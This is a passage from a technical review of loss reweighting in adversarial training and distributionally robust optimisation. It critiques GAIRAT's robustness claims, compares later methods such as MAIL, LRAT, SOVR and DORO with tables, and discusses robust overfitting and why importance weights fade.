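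So training the baseline for too long did not fully explain the gain, and the gain persisted when PGD ran for up to 100 steps. There were some warning signs, though. PGD+, a stronger version of the attack that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points, lowered the final GAIRAT model's accuracy by 3.4 points but ordinary training's by only 0.7. An appendix reports that on a smaller network, accuracy fell to around 40% for both GAIRAT and ordinary training under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which directly raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the right one.

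The paper also reports one comparison under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020 as a standard test. A GAIRAT variant trained with 500,000 extra images scored 59.64%, and the unweighted method it was built on scored 59.53%. The variant was trained on CW attacks as well as PGD, so even this 0.11-point gain isn't evidence for the original GAIRAT.

### Rescaling the model's outputs

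A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied all the logits by a constant α before the softmax while the attack was searching. This changes the direction of the search but not the model's predictions, because the highest logit stays the highest.

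They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 with its published code and tried values of α from 0.01 to 100. A value of 10 was the most damaging to GAIRAT. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, and the unscaled results come from the GAIRAT paper.

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

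An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the fair comparison is between the models' lowest accuracies, which are 46.08% for ordinary adversarial training and 43.27% for GAIRAT. Rescaling weakened attacks on the ordinary model, so testing that model alone would not have revealed the problem. GAIRAT still gave some protection, since an undefended model's accuracy would fall to nearly zero, but less than the method it was meant to improve.

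### Gradient masking

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the original scores to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer point an attack toward the alterations that would fool it. Those alterations still exist, so the model looks robust to a gradient-based attack but isn't.

The formula for the gradient suggests how this could happen. Let z_k be the logit for class k, p_k its probability and y the right class. The gradient that PGD follows is

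$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each wrong class k pulls the image toward itself with strength p_k. Suppose the right class has a logit of 1.0, its nearest rival has 0.8, and the other eight classes have 0. The rival is by far the easiest class to reach, but it supplies only 22% of the total pull. The other eight supply the rest, in mostly useless directions. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 99.7%.

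Hitaj and colleagues emphasise that scaling makes the gradient stronger. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so its strength should matter only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The change in the gradient's direction may well matter more. That change would also explain why CW, which targets the wrong class with the highest logit, works so well against GAIRAT. On an ordinary model the logits are usually further apart, and multiplying them by 10 pushes many probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient nearly disappears.

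One standard check for masking is to attack the model without using its gradients. Such an attack has less information, so it should fool the model less often. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) ran two such attacks on a wide ResNet in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*. GAIRAT's accuracy was about 52% under both, lower than its 57% under a 100-step PGD attack. Ordinary training showed the expected pattern, with 60% and 61% under the gradient-free attacks and 54% under PGD.

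Hitaj and colleagues say that reweighting causes this by biasing the model toward some images at the expense of others. Kanai and colleagues found that under GAIRAT and similar methods, the two groups of margins merged into a single group near zero. The weights had mainly lowered the margins of the easy images, without raising those of the hard ones. Margins near zero mean that the logits are closely spaced, which is when rescaling them helps an attack.

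GAIRAT's use of κ probably made the problem worse. PGD both generates the training examples and sets their weights, so once PGD fails on an image, the image's weight falls almost to zero, whether PGD failed because the image is safe or because the gradient is misleading. If the gradient is misleading, training largely ignores an image that is still vulnerable. None of these studies tested this feedback directly, but it follows from the formula.

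### Better measures of vulnerability

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, kept the idea of weighting vulnerable images but blamed κ, the count used to measure vulnerability. It takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In their example, PGD stalled on an image after about 14 steps and had not fooled the model after 50, so the image counted as very safe under κ. A version of the attack with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model on the 15th step.

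Their method, MAIL, replaces κ with the probability of the right class minus the probability of the most likely wrong one, usually on the attacked image. This margin m runs from −1 to 1, and the weight is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m-\beta)}}$$

with settings γ and β. Replacing κ with m raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36% to 44% on an 18-layer network. This is more evidence against a strong blocking effect, because m is close to being another way of writing the loss (with two classes, each determines the other). But 44.2% was still slightly below ordinary training's 44.9%, even though MAIL was more than six points ahead under PGD.

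MAIL's settings may be part of the reason. With γ = 10 and β = −0.5, an image on the boundary gets less than a hundredth of the weight of one that the model mislabels with full confidence. These settings mainly emphasise images far on the wrong side of the boundary, although MAIL's stated purpose is to emphasise images near it.

Gao and colleagues instead attribute GAIRAT's weakness to images that are safe under one attack but vulnerable under another. They ranked the 50,000 training images by vulnerability to PGD and again by vulnerability to CW, and the top 10,000 images were largely different in the two rankings. Weights based on PGD can therefore be too low for images that are vulnerable to CW. This can't be the whole explanation, because GAIRAT still did badly against CW when Gao and colleagues trained it on CW attacks instead.

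Their own method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with both PGD and CW and weights the two results separately. It also guarantees each image a minimum total weight, so that no image is ignored. They describe this as reweighting within each image's set of variants and not between images, although their formula gives less total weight to an image that resists both attacks. The weights differ only mildly. For PGD, the weight is proportional to √(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right class, so the hard example in the earlier batch of eight would get 2.3 times the weight of an easy one. LRAT gained 1.9 points under PGD and 0.8 under CW, the two attacks it trained on, but under AutoAttack it only matched ordinary training, at 48.60% against 48.57%. Generating two attacks per image also takes more computation.

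### Changing the loss instead of its weight

Kanai and colleagues concluded that multiplying the loss by a weight is a poor way to improve a model's performance on hard images. With two classes, a weight of w changes the size of the log loss's gradient with respect to the margin z from 1 − p to w(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Once z is large, 1 − p is about e^(−z), so the gradient shrinks quickly and the margin grows only like log(wt) over training time t. Making the weight ten times larger eventually adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the margin.

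Their alternative is the one-versus-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$-z_y+\sum_k\log\left(1+e^{z_k}\right)$$

Now the right logit rises like log(wt) and each wrong one falls at the same rate, so the margin eventually becomes twice as large, whatever the weights. The proof covers a toy problem where the logits can move freely. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the final ratio was 1.87, surprisingly close to 2.

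The full method, SOVR, uses the new loss only for the images in each batch with the smallest margins (40% of them for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10) and the usual loss for the rest. Under AutoAttack it scored 49.4%, against 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training, and 53.1% against 51.9% on a wide ResNet. It also scored higher on two other image datasets. Applying the new loss to every image did worse than applying it to 40%, because the gap between training and test performance widened. Singling out hard images therefore helped, but the benefit came from the different shape of the loss rather than from a larger weight, since SOVR multiplies the new loss by 0.4.

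### Four retests under AutoAttack

Fakorede and colleagues proposed another scheme, VIR, which weights each image based on the model's confidence in the unaltered image and how much the attack changes the model's prediction. They suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL fail against strong attacks because both give easy images too little weight.

Each of the four replies to GAIRAT retested it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Each also combined its own method with TRADES, which trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

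| Reply | Ordinary training | GAIRAT | Reply's method | TRADES | Reply's method with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | 44.9 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| LRAT | 48.6 | 32.6 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| SOVR | 48.0 | 37.7 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| VIR | 47.9 | 32.9 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

GAIRAT trails ordinary adversarial training by 10 to 16 points in every row, a much larger gap than Hitaj and colleagues found. The three replies that reweight the usual loss are all within a point of ordinary adversarial training. On this evidence, reweighting the usual loss adds essentially nothing to adversarial training of image classifiers once the attack is strong enough.

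The results are better in the TRADES columns, where MAIL and VIR gain more than two points. Weights may do less harm here because TRADES keeps an unweighted loss on every unaltered image, so no image drops out of training. Another possible reason is that MAIL's largest possible weight with TRADES is about seven times its smallest, while the ratio can exceed three million with ordinary training.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven weighting. TRADES includes a penalty whose coefficient trades accuracy on unaltered images for robustness, and both methods lost some of that accuracy, about 2.2 points for MAIL and 1.5 for VIR. The coefficient was 4 for plain TRADES and 5 for the version with VIR, whose weights are never below 1.6, so the penalty was at least twice as strong on every image once weighting began. Some of VIR's gain could come from the stronger penalty rather than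 its uneven distribution, and a fair test would have given plain TRADES a larger coefficient too.

### Unequal treatment after GAIRAT

Later work still treats images unequally but has moved away from weighting the loss. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, vary how far the attack may alter each image. Robust images get a larger limit and vulnerable ones a smaller one, which makes easy images harder instead of neglecting them. Fakorede et al. report gains over standard adversarial training, including against strong attacks.

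Li and Spratling (2025) found that many of the least vulnerable training images had very large margins. The model still labelled some of them correctly after a change about 30 times the permitted size. They conclude that training sacrifices vulnerable images, and they propose regularising those images to prevent this. The finding supports the complaint that equal weighting devotes training effort to images that are already safe. However, they measured the margins along the direction of an attack, and tests of GAIRAT showed that resistance in that direction can be misleading.

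Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, apply the idea to fast adversarial training, which uses attacks that need less computation. They argue that training on images far from the boundary adds computation and worsens results, and they use a margin to measure how vulnerable each image is. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, they report up to 76% greater efficiency than the best existing fast methods, along with higher accuracy both with and without attacks. They also tested the method in searches for robust network designs. The efficiency claim is easier to accept, since spending less computation on safe images is worthwhile even if accuracy only stays the same. The gain in accuracy under attack needs to be checked with the tests that GAIRAT failed, namely AutoAttack, rescaled logits and attacks that use no gradients.

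## Training on only the hardest images

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that giving more weight to attackable images relieves robust overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) concludes nearly the opposite, that robust overfitting happens because the model fits the hard images. A year later, another group attributed it to images with low losses. All three groups worked mainly on CIFAR-10, so different datasets don't explain the disagreement.

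### Ranking images by difficulty

Liu and colleagues trained a model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and recorded each image's loss under attack in every epoch. An image's difficulty is the rank of its average loss over the whole run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The hardest images score near 0 in the 2021 paper and near 1 in the 2024 version.)

The difficulty ranking hardly depends on the model. Switching from an 18-layer ResNet to a wide ResNet moved the average image by about 0.03 on this scale, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. The attack matters more, since rankings with and without PGD differed by 0.17. The easiest images in a class look much alike, while the hardest are more varied and include some that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

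### Three training sets of 10,000 images

Liu and colleagues then trained 18-layer ResNets for 200 epochs on only 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. They used either the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and they tested every model on the full test set.

Robust accuracy did not fall during training on the easiest images, while training on the random images produced the usual robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues show these results as curves, without exact accuracies. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Poor optimisation doesn't seem to explain the low accuracy. They tried lower learning rates, another optimiser and a run of 600 epochs, and none raised robust accuracy significantly above 10%, although the other optimiser fit the training images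 better. They saw the same pattern with sets of 20,000 images from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

Liu and colleagues call the result on the hardest set more severe overfitting, which is true of the gap between training and test performance. But robust overfitting means a decline in test accuracy during training, and accuracy can't fall much if it never gets far above chance.

Ordinary training and training with FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack, showed no severe robust overfitting. In these cases, models trained on the hardest images learned something useful, and the difference between the easy and hard sets was much smaller. Liu and colleagues ranked the images separately for each kind of training, so the hardest 10,000 were not always the same images. Still, the size of the attack clearly matters, because the decline on the random and hardest sets became steadily worse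 as the researchers raised the PGD limit from 2/255 to 4/255 and 6/255.

They also trained on the whole dataset and tracked the loss on groups of images sorted by difficulty. The loss fell fastest for the easiest tenth early in training and for the harder groups late in training, when robust test error also rose. This experiment is closer to normal practice than training on a subset, but it shows only that the two late changes happened together.

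### Why fitting hard images might do harm

Liu and colleagues first analysed a linear classifier. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1, and that each input is random noise of fixed size around the point y·r·η, where η is a direction of length 1. A large r puts the two classes far apart and makes the examples easy. The training examples all have the same value of r, while the test set mixes several values r_k in proportions p_k. If the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples, the robust test error is

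$$\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r)-b\big)$$

where b is the attack limit and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The function g(r) is the cosine of the angle between η and the direction that the classifier learns. It rises with r, because the noise hides η less when the classes are far apart.

For example, suppose that every test example has r_k = 3, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.6 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 0.3% and 3.6%. With b = 1, the error rates are 4.5% and 21%, so the gap widens from about 3 percentage points to 17. Liu and colleagues proved that the gap always grows with the attack limit, provided a linear classifier can still separate the training examples under attack.

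For general models, they derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. A high value suggests that small alterations can have large effects. The bound applies once the training loss C is low enough, and it increases with

$$\gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

where h measures how far an attack can move the output and σ² is the variance of the label given the image. Difficulty in this theorem therefore means that the label is hard to predict from the pixels. That covers mislabelled images, but not necessarily a clearly labelled image that is easy to attack.

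When the training data mix several levels of difficulty, each level gives its own bound, and the largest applies. The hard images' bound takes effect only after their loss has fallen, which fits the timing in the experiments. As a check, Liu and colleagues estimated the constant for trained models. At 8/255, the estimate was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, compared with 12 times at 2/255. But these estimates are upper bounds on the constant, so they only loosely support a theorem about a lower bound.

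### Using hard images without fully fitting them

Liu and colleagues found that deleting the hard images wasn't the best remedy. They began with the easiest 10,000 images and added harder ones in steps of 10,000. With early stopping, the models kept improving as the set grew. The researchers concluded that training should use the hard images "adaptively", without forcing the model to fit them completely.

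Instance-adaptive training gives hard images a smaller attack limit, and self-adaptive training gives them less weight. Self-adaptive training replaces each label with a running mixture of the label and the model's own predictions. It gives the hardest tenth of images a weight of about 0.4, compared with nearly 1 for the easiest tenth.

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse of GAIRAT, weighting each image by the probability the model assigns to the right label under attack. In the earlier batch of eight, this would cut the hard example's weight from 12.5% to less than 1%. They also tried softer targets, training the model to match both the label and either its own earlier predictions or its prediction on the unaltered image. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

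| Setting | Baseline | Less weight on hard images | Softer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.48 | 46.15 | 51.17 |
| Fine-tuning on extra data, CIFAR-10 | 55.49 | 56.41 | 56.55 |
| Fine-tuning on extra data, SVHN | 72.18 | 72.72 | 73.17 |

These gains remain under the attack that revealed GAIRAT's weakness, but the gains from lower weights are small. Softer targets do better in every row, by a wide margin in the first. The fast-training comparison also used no early stopping, so stopping the baseline sooner might have narrowed the gap.

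### The case against low-loss images

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, observed that robust overfitting appears with a strong attack, when many training images have high losses and many others have low ones, but not with a weak attack, when most have low losses. To find out which images caused the overfitting, they left out images according to their loss during training.

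Robust overfitting disappeared when Yu and colleagues left out low-loss images from the start, but remained when they left out high-loss images from about epoch 100, a later start chosen to keep training stable. The overfitting came mainly from images whose losses became low after the learning rate fell at epoch 100, rather than from those whose losses were already low. Yu and colleagues suggest that as a model grows more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some images, and continuing to fit those images does harm.

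The proposed remedy, MLCAT, is meant to keep any loss from falling below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the right class, so "low-loss" images include some that the model still gets wrong.

One version of MLCAT multiplies each low loss until it equals 1.5, so an image with a loss of 0.2 counts 7.5 times as much as usual. Although MLCAT is based on the view that low-loss images cause robust overfitting, this version gives them extra weight, which is meant to make the training steps too large for the model to fit them. The method seemed to work under PGD, where robust accuracy was 56.90% at its best and 56.87% at the end of training. Under AutoAttack, however, its best accuracy was 28.12%, compared with 47.99% for ordinary adversarial training, which shows that a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove a model is robust. Yu and colleagues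 expected this weakness and included the method only to test their explanation of overfitting.

The other version shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss on low-loss images, then computes those images' training gradients at the shifted point. This makes the images harder to fit without changing their weights in the loss. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in percent.

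| Network | Training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | Ordinary | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| 18-layer ResNet | MLCAT, shifted parameters | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 52.13 | 46.09 |
| Wide ResNet | MLCAT, shifted parameters | 54.65 | 54.56 |

This version nearly eliminated the decline and beat ordinary training with early stopping by about 2.5 points. It also did better on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

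### How far the accounts fit together

Much of the conflict between Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues comes from their definitions. Liu and colleagues average the loss over the whole run, while Yu and colleagues use its current value. Consider an image with a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.3 for the next 100. Its average is 1.4, which could easily place it among the harder images, but by Yu and colleagues' measure it is a low-loss image from epoch 100. Both groups may be describing the same event, in which the model starts to fit images that previously had a high loss.

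Other measurements are consistent with this. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that after the learning rate first fell, the share of training images with losses below 0.5 grew to more than 40% under ordinary adversarial training. With MLCAT's shifted parameters, it was 20% at epoch 200.

Leaving out high-loss images from epoch 100 onward, when the model begins to fit them, did not prevent robust overfitting. It should have if the hardest images were the only cause, so images of medium difficulty probably contribute too. Neither group checked how much its set of harmful images overlapped with the other's.

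GAIRAT's effect on robust overfitting was modest. Its accuracy under PGD fell by about 4 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, compared with about 5 for ordinary adversarial training. PGD later proved misleading on GAIRAT models. Even if the improvement was real, it may not have come from fitting the hard images better. Kanai and colleagues found that GAIRAT mainly lowered the margins of easy images. This would have kept many losses from becoming very low, as Yu and colleagues recommend, and would also be consistent with Liu and colleagues' account.

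The failure of training on only the hardest 10,000 images is also weak evidence about moderate reweighting of a full dataset, because the experiment gives the other 40,000 images a weight of zero for the entire run. The KL divergence between those weights and equal weights is log 5, or about 1.6, which is twice the largest radius that Zhang and colleagues chose for WARDEN. GAIRAT's weights can be almost as uneven at a given moment, but they change as the model learns, and they come after a period of equal weighting. Distributionally robust optimisation would also return weight to an easy image if its loss rose. A model trained only on the hardest images never sees the typical ones, which Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue rule out most of the wrong patterns.

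The accounts also make different assumptions about training error. GAIRAT's rationale is that networks lack the capacity to fit all the attacked images. Liu and colleagues assume that modern networks can fit them, and their theorem for general models applies only once the loss is low. They add that robust overfitting usually doesn't occur when a model can't fit its training set. Extra weight on a hard image might therefore help while the model is still learning the general pattern, but do harm once it starts memorising individual images. None of the three papers tested this by changing the same weights at different stages of training.

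### Removing hard and easy images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, make a more direct comparison by removing 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and keeping the other 40,000. They ranked the images' difficulty by how often the model got each one wrong during training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images removed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
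|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the easiest images made the model less robust, which is evidence that they are not mainly a burden. Removing the hardest images made it more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learns features from the hard images that help with normal inputs but that an attacker can manipulate.

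The benefit of removing hard images seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that adding them helps when training stops early. Timing may explain the difference. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues trained on all the images for 100 epochs before dropping the hard ones, and robust accuracy still improved. A model could therefore learn something from hard images early in training and avoid memorising them later.

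The evidence on that timing is now fairly consistent. Lee and colleagues found that after the learning rate fell, training accuracy on the easy images stayed the same, while training accuracy on the hard ones began to rise and robust test accuracy dropped. The effect was stronger with larger attack limits, as Liu and colleagues had also found.

Researchers still disagree about what to do with hard examples. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) seeks them out, arguing that overconfidence on certain attacked examples makes adversarially trained models unfair. Lee and colleagues keep the hard images but soften their labels in proportion to their difficulty. They chose not to delete the images because they had no workable way to find how difficult an image must be before it does more harm than good.

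## When the high-loss examples are noise

Any rule that gives more weight to high losses will pick out labelling errors along with real weaknesses, because the loss on a mislabelled example tends to rise as the model improves. A hard example with a correct label can still be useful for training, but a mislabelled one trains the model towards the wrong answer. The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from research on training without attacks, where the aim is to do well on rare groups of examples. That research also found that reweighting the losses may end up having almost no effect in a large network, which is a separate problem.

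### Raising the weight of the worst group

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. If nearly all the waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water, a network can rely on the background and still be right most of the time. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs, with the task of recognising blond hair. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.

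Their method, Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. It keeps a weight q_g for each group g and updates it at every step according to the group's current loss ℓ_g:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\nu\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\nu\ell_h}}$$

The model then takes a gradient step in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight. The step size ν controls how fast the weights move. Suppose ν is 0.01 and two groups have losses of 3.0 and 0.2. The ratio of their weights grows by about 2.8% per step, so after 100 steps the higher-loss group has 16 times the other's weight. KL weights with a temperature of 1 would reach that ratio immediately and stay there, but under Group DRO the ratio keeps growing as long as the gap in losses remains.

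Averaging within groups gives some protection against outliers. If one of the 56 waterbirds on land has a loss of 6.0 and the others have losses of 0.2, the group's average only rises from 0.2 to 0.3. However, the developer has to know the groups. Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

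The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

In the first row, both methods classified essentially every training image correctly, including those in the worst group. Every training loss was close to zero, so Group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce, and the failures appeared only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues say that Group DRO did not improve results here, which is true of CelebA but hard to reconcile with the 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

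In the other two rows, the penalty was 1,000 times its usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds, which prevented the network from fitting every training image. The network had to get some images wrong, and the objective determined which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-loss training got only 36% of the worst group's training images right, while Group DRO got 97.5%.

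These rows somewhat overstate Group DRO's advantage, because the same restrictions make average-loss training much worse than before. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2 points. Sampling every group equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% and 83.3%, so most of the gain on images didn't require worst-case weights. On MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, equal sampling did slightly worse than average-loss training (64.8% against 66.4%) and Group DRO reached 77.7%, so group size was evidently a poor guide to how much weight a group needed on that task.

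### Why weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen weights lose their effect. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, for most of the ratios, they made no difference that Byrd and Lipton could distinguish from plain averaging. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The comparison slightly favours the first figure, since each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs.)

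A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weighting, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward, because how much the developer's chosen weights matter then depends on an apparently unrelated quantity. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of how the effect fades.

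Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the explanation to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is training on the plain average.) The simplest case is a linear model f(x) with a squared loss, for which each training step is

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-s\sum_{i}q_i\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

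where s is the step size. Whatever the weights are, the step only adds multiples of the training inputs to θ. If the model has more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters that training can reach in this way fits every example perfectly. Training that drives the loss to zero has to end there. The weights affect the route and the speed but not the destination.

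For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, with s = 1, each step multiplies the error on example i by 1 − qᵢ. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, ten steps leave 35% of the error on the second example, compared with 0.1% under equal weights. After 100 steps, both errors are negligible under either weighting, and the two models are practically identical. Zhai and colleagues confirmed the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where plain averaging, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

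When a linear classifier is trained with the log loss, its parameters grow forever, but their direction settles on the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The weights on the examples don't affect this final direction. This fits Kanai and colleagues' calculation that extra weight adds little to a margin in the long run.

Zhai and colleagues also proved that light regularisation doesn't help. If a regularised, reweighted network still gets its squared training loss below a small number c, its predictions differ from the unweighted network's by at most a multiple of √c. Regularisation has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the training fit, as it was for Sagawa and colleagues.

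The proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks trained for a very long time without early stopping, so they apply only loosely to practical networks. Adversarial training is further from these conditions than ordinary training because, as the GAIRAT paper found, attacked examples are harder to fit. Weights should therefore keep more of their effect in adversarial training, at least until the model starts to memorise. For CAPO, whose squared loss has a finite target, the theory suggests that weights would matter little if the model could hit the target on every prompt.

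When a model can't fit every example, fitting some better means fitting others worse. Weights have a lasting effect under these conditions, but extra weight on a mislabelled example also makes the model fit correctly labelled examples worse.

### DRO with corrupted data

A year before that theoretical work, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested how outliers affect DRO when the developer doesn't know the groups and DRO has to weight individual examples by their losses, as most schemes for adversarial training do. They first used COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 people, to predict who would reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-square DRO were both less accurate than plain averaging, overall and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down from epoch to epoch. The DRO losses fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimiser was working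 as intended.

Zhai and colleagues then trained a model on the plain average loss, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the two DRO methods were stable and accurate. This evidence about noise is limited, because deleting a fifth of the data by loss must also remove many difficult but correct examples. More convincingly, they then flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data at random, which made both DRO methods inaccurate and unstable again but only slightly hurt plain averaging.

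The randomly flipped labels are wrong by construction, so this experiment isolates the effect of bad labels. But the noise level was high, and the network had only two layers.

### Discarding the top of each batch

The remedy, also called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), adds one operation to each training step. The algorithm

1. computes the losses for a batch of n examples and sorts them;
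2. discards the highest ⌊fn⌋ losses, where f is a fraction that the developer chooses and the brackets mean rounding down;
3. applies the usual DRO weighting to the rest and takes a gradient step.

An example dropped from one batch stays in the dataset and can be used again in a later epoch if its loss has fallen. The fraction dropped, f, should be at least the true share of outliers, which the developer usually doesn't know.

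Suppose the earlier batch of eight, with seven losses of 0.2 and one of 3.0, gains a ninth example with a wrong label and a loss of 6.0. The model correctly gives that label a probability of only about one in 400. With f = 12.5%, the algorithm discards one of the nine examples, the mislabelled one. The table gives the weights before and after this step.

| Rule | Mislabelled example, no trimming | Hard example, no trimming | Hard example, after trimming |
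|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| KL, τ = 5 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Chi-square, threshold 0 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| KL, τ = 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

At τ = 1, the mislabelled example gets 93% of the weight. The hard example, which the weighting was supposed to help, gets less than half of what it would get under plain averaging. CVaR does better because it caps the weight on each example, which stops either one from taking the other's share. But if CVaR covered only the worst ninth of the batch, the mislabelled example would get all the weight. Trimming removes the mislabelled example, which restores the original batch of eight and its weights.

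The gains were smaller on real data. Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR, trimmed | Chi-square | Chi-square, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
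| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in all six comparisons. The COMPAS gains and the CVaR gain on CelebA are larger than the reported uncertainty, but the 95% intervals overlap in the other three. The trimmed versions also had one more setting to tune than plain DRO, which should favour them a little. On CelebA, plain CVaR lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%, a large loss for a 12-point gain in worst-group accuracy. With chi-square weights, trimming lowered average accuracy on CelebA by a further 1.7 points.

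Trimming made training only somewhat steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between epochs was 21 points under CVaR, 17 with trimming added, and 9 under plain averaging. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends heavily on which epoch's model the developer keeps, and Zhai and colleagues chose it using group labels on the validation data. They tried several ways of choosing without those labels and found none satisfactory, so their results don't show what a developer who doesn't know the groups would achieve.

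### What trimming throws away

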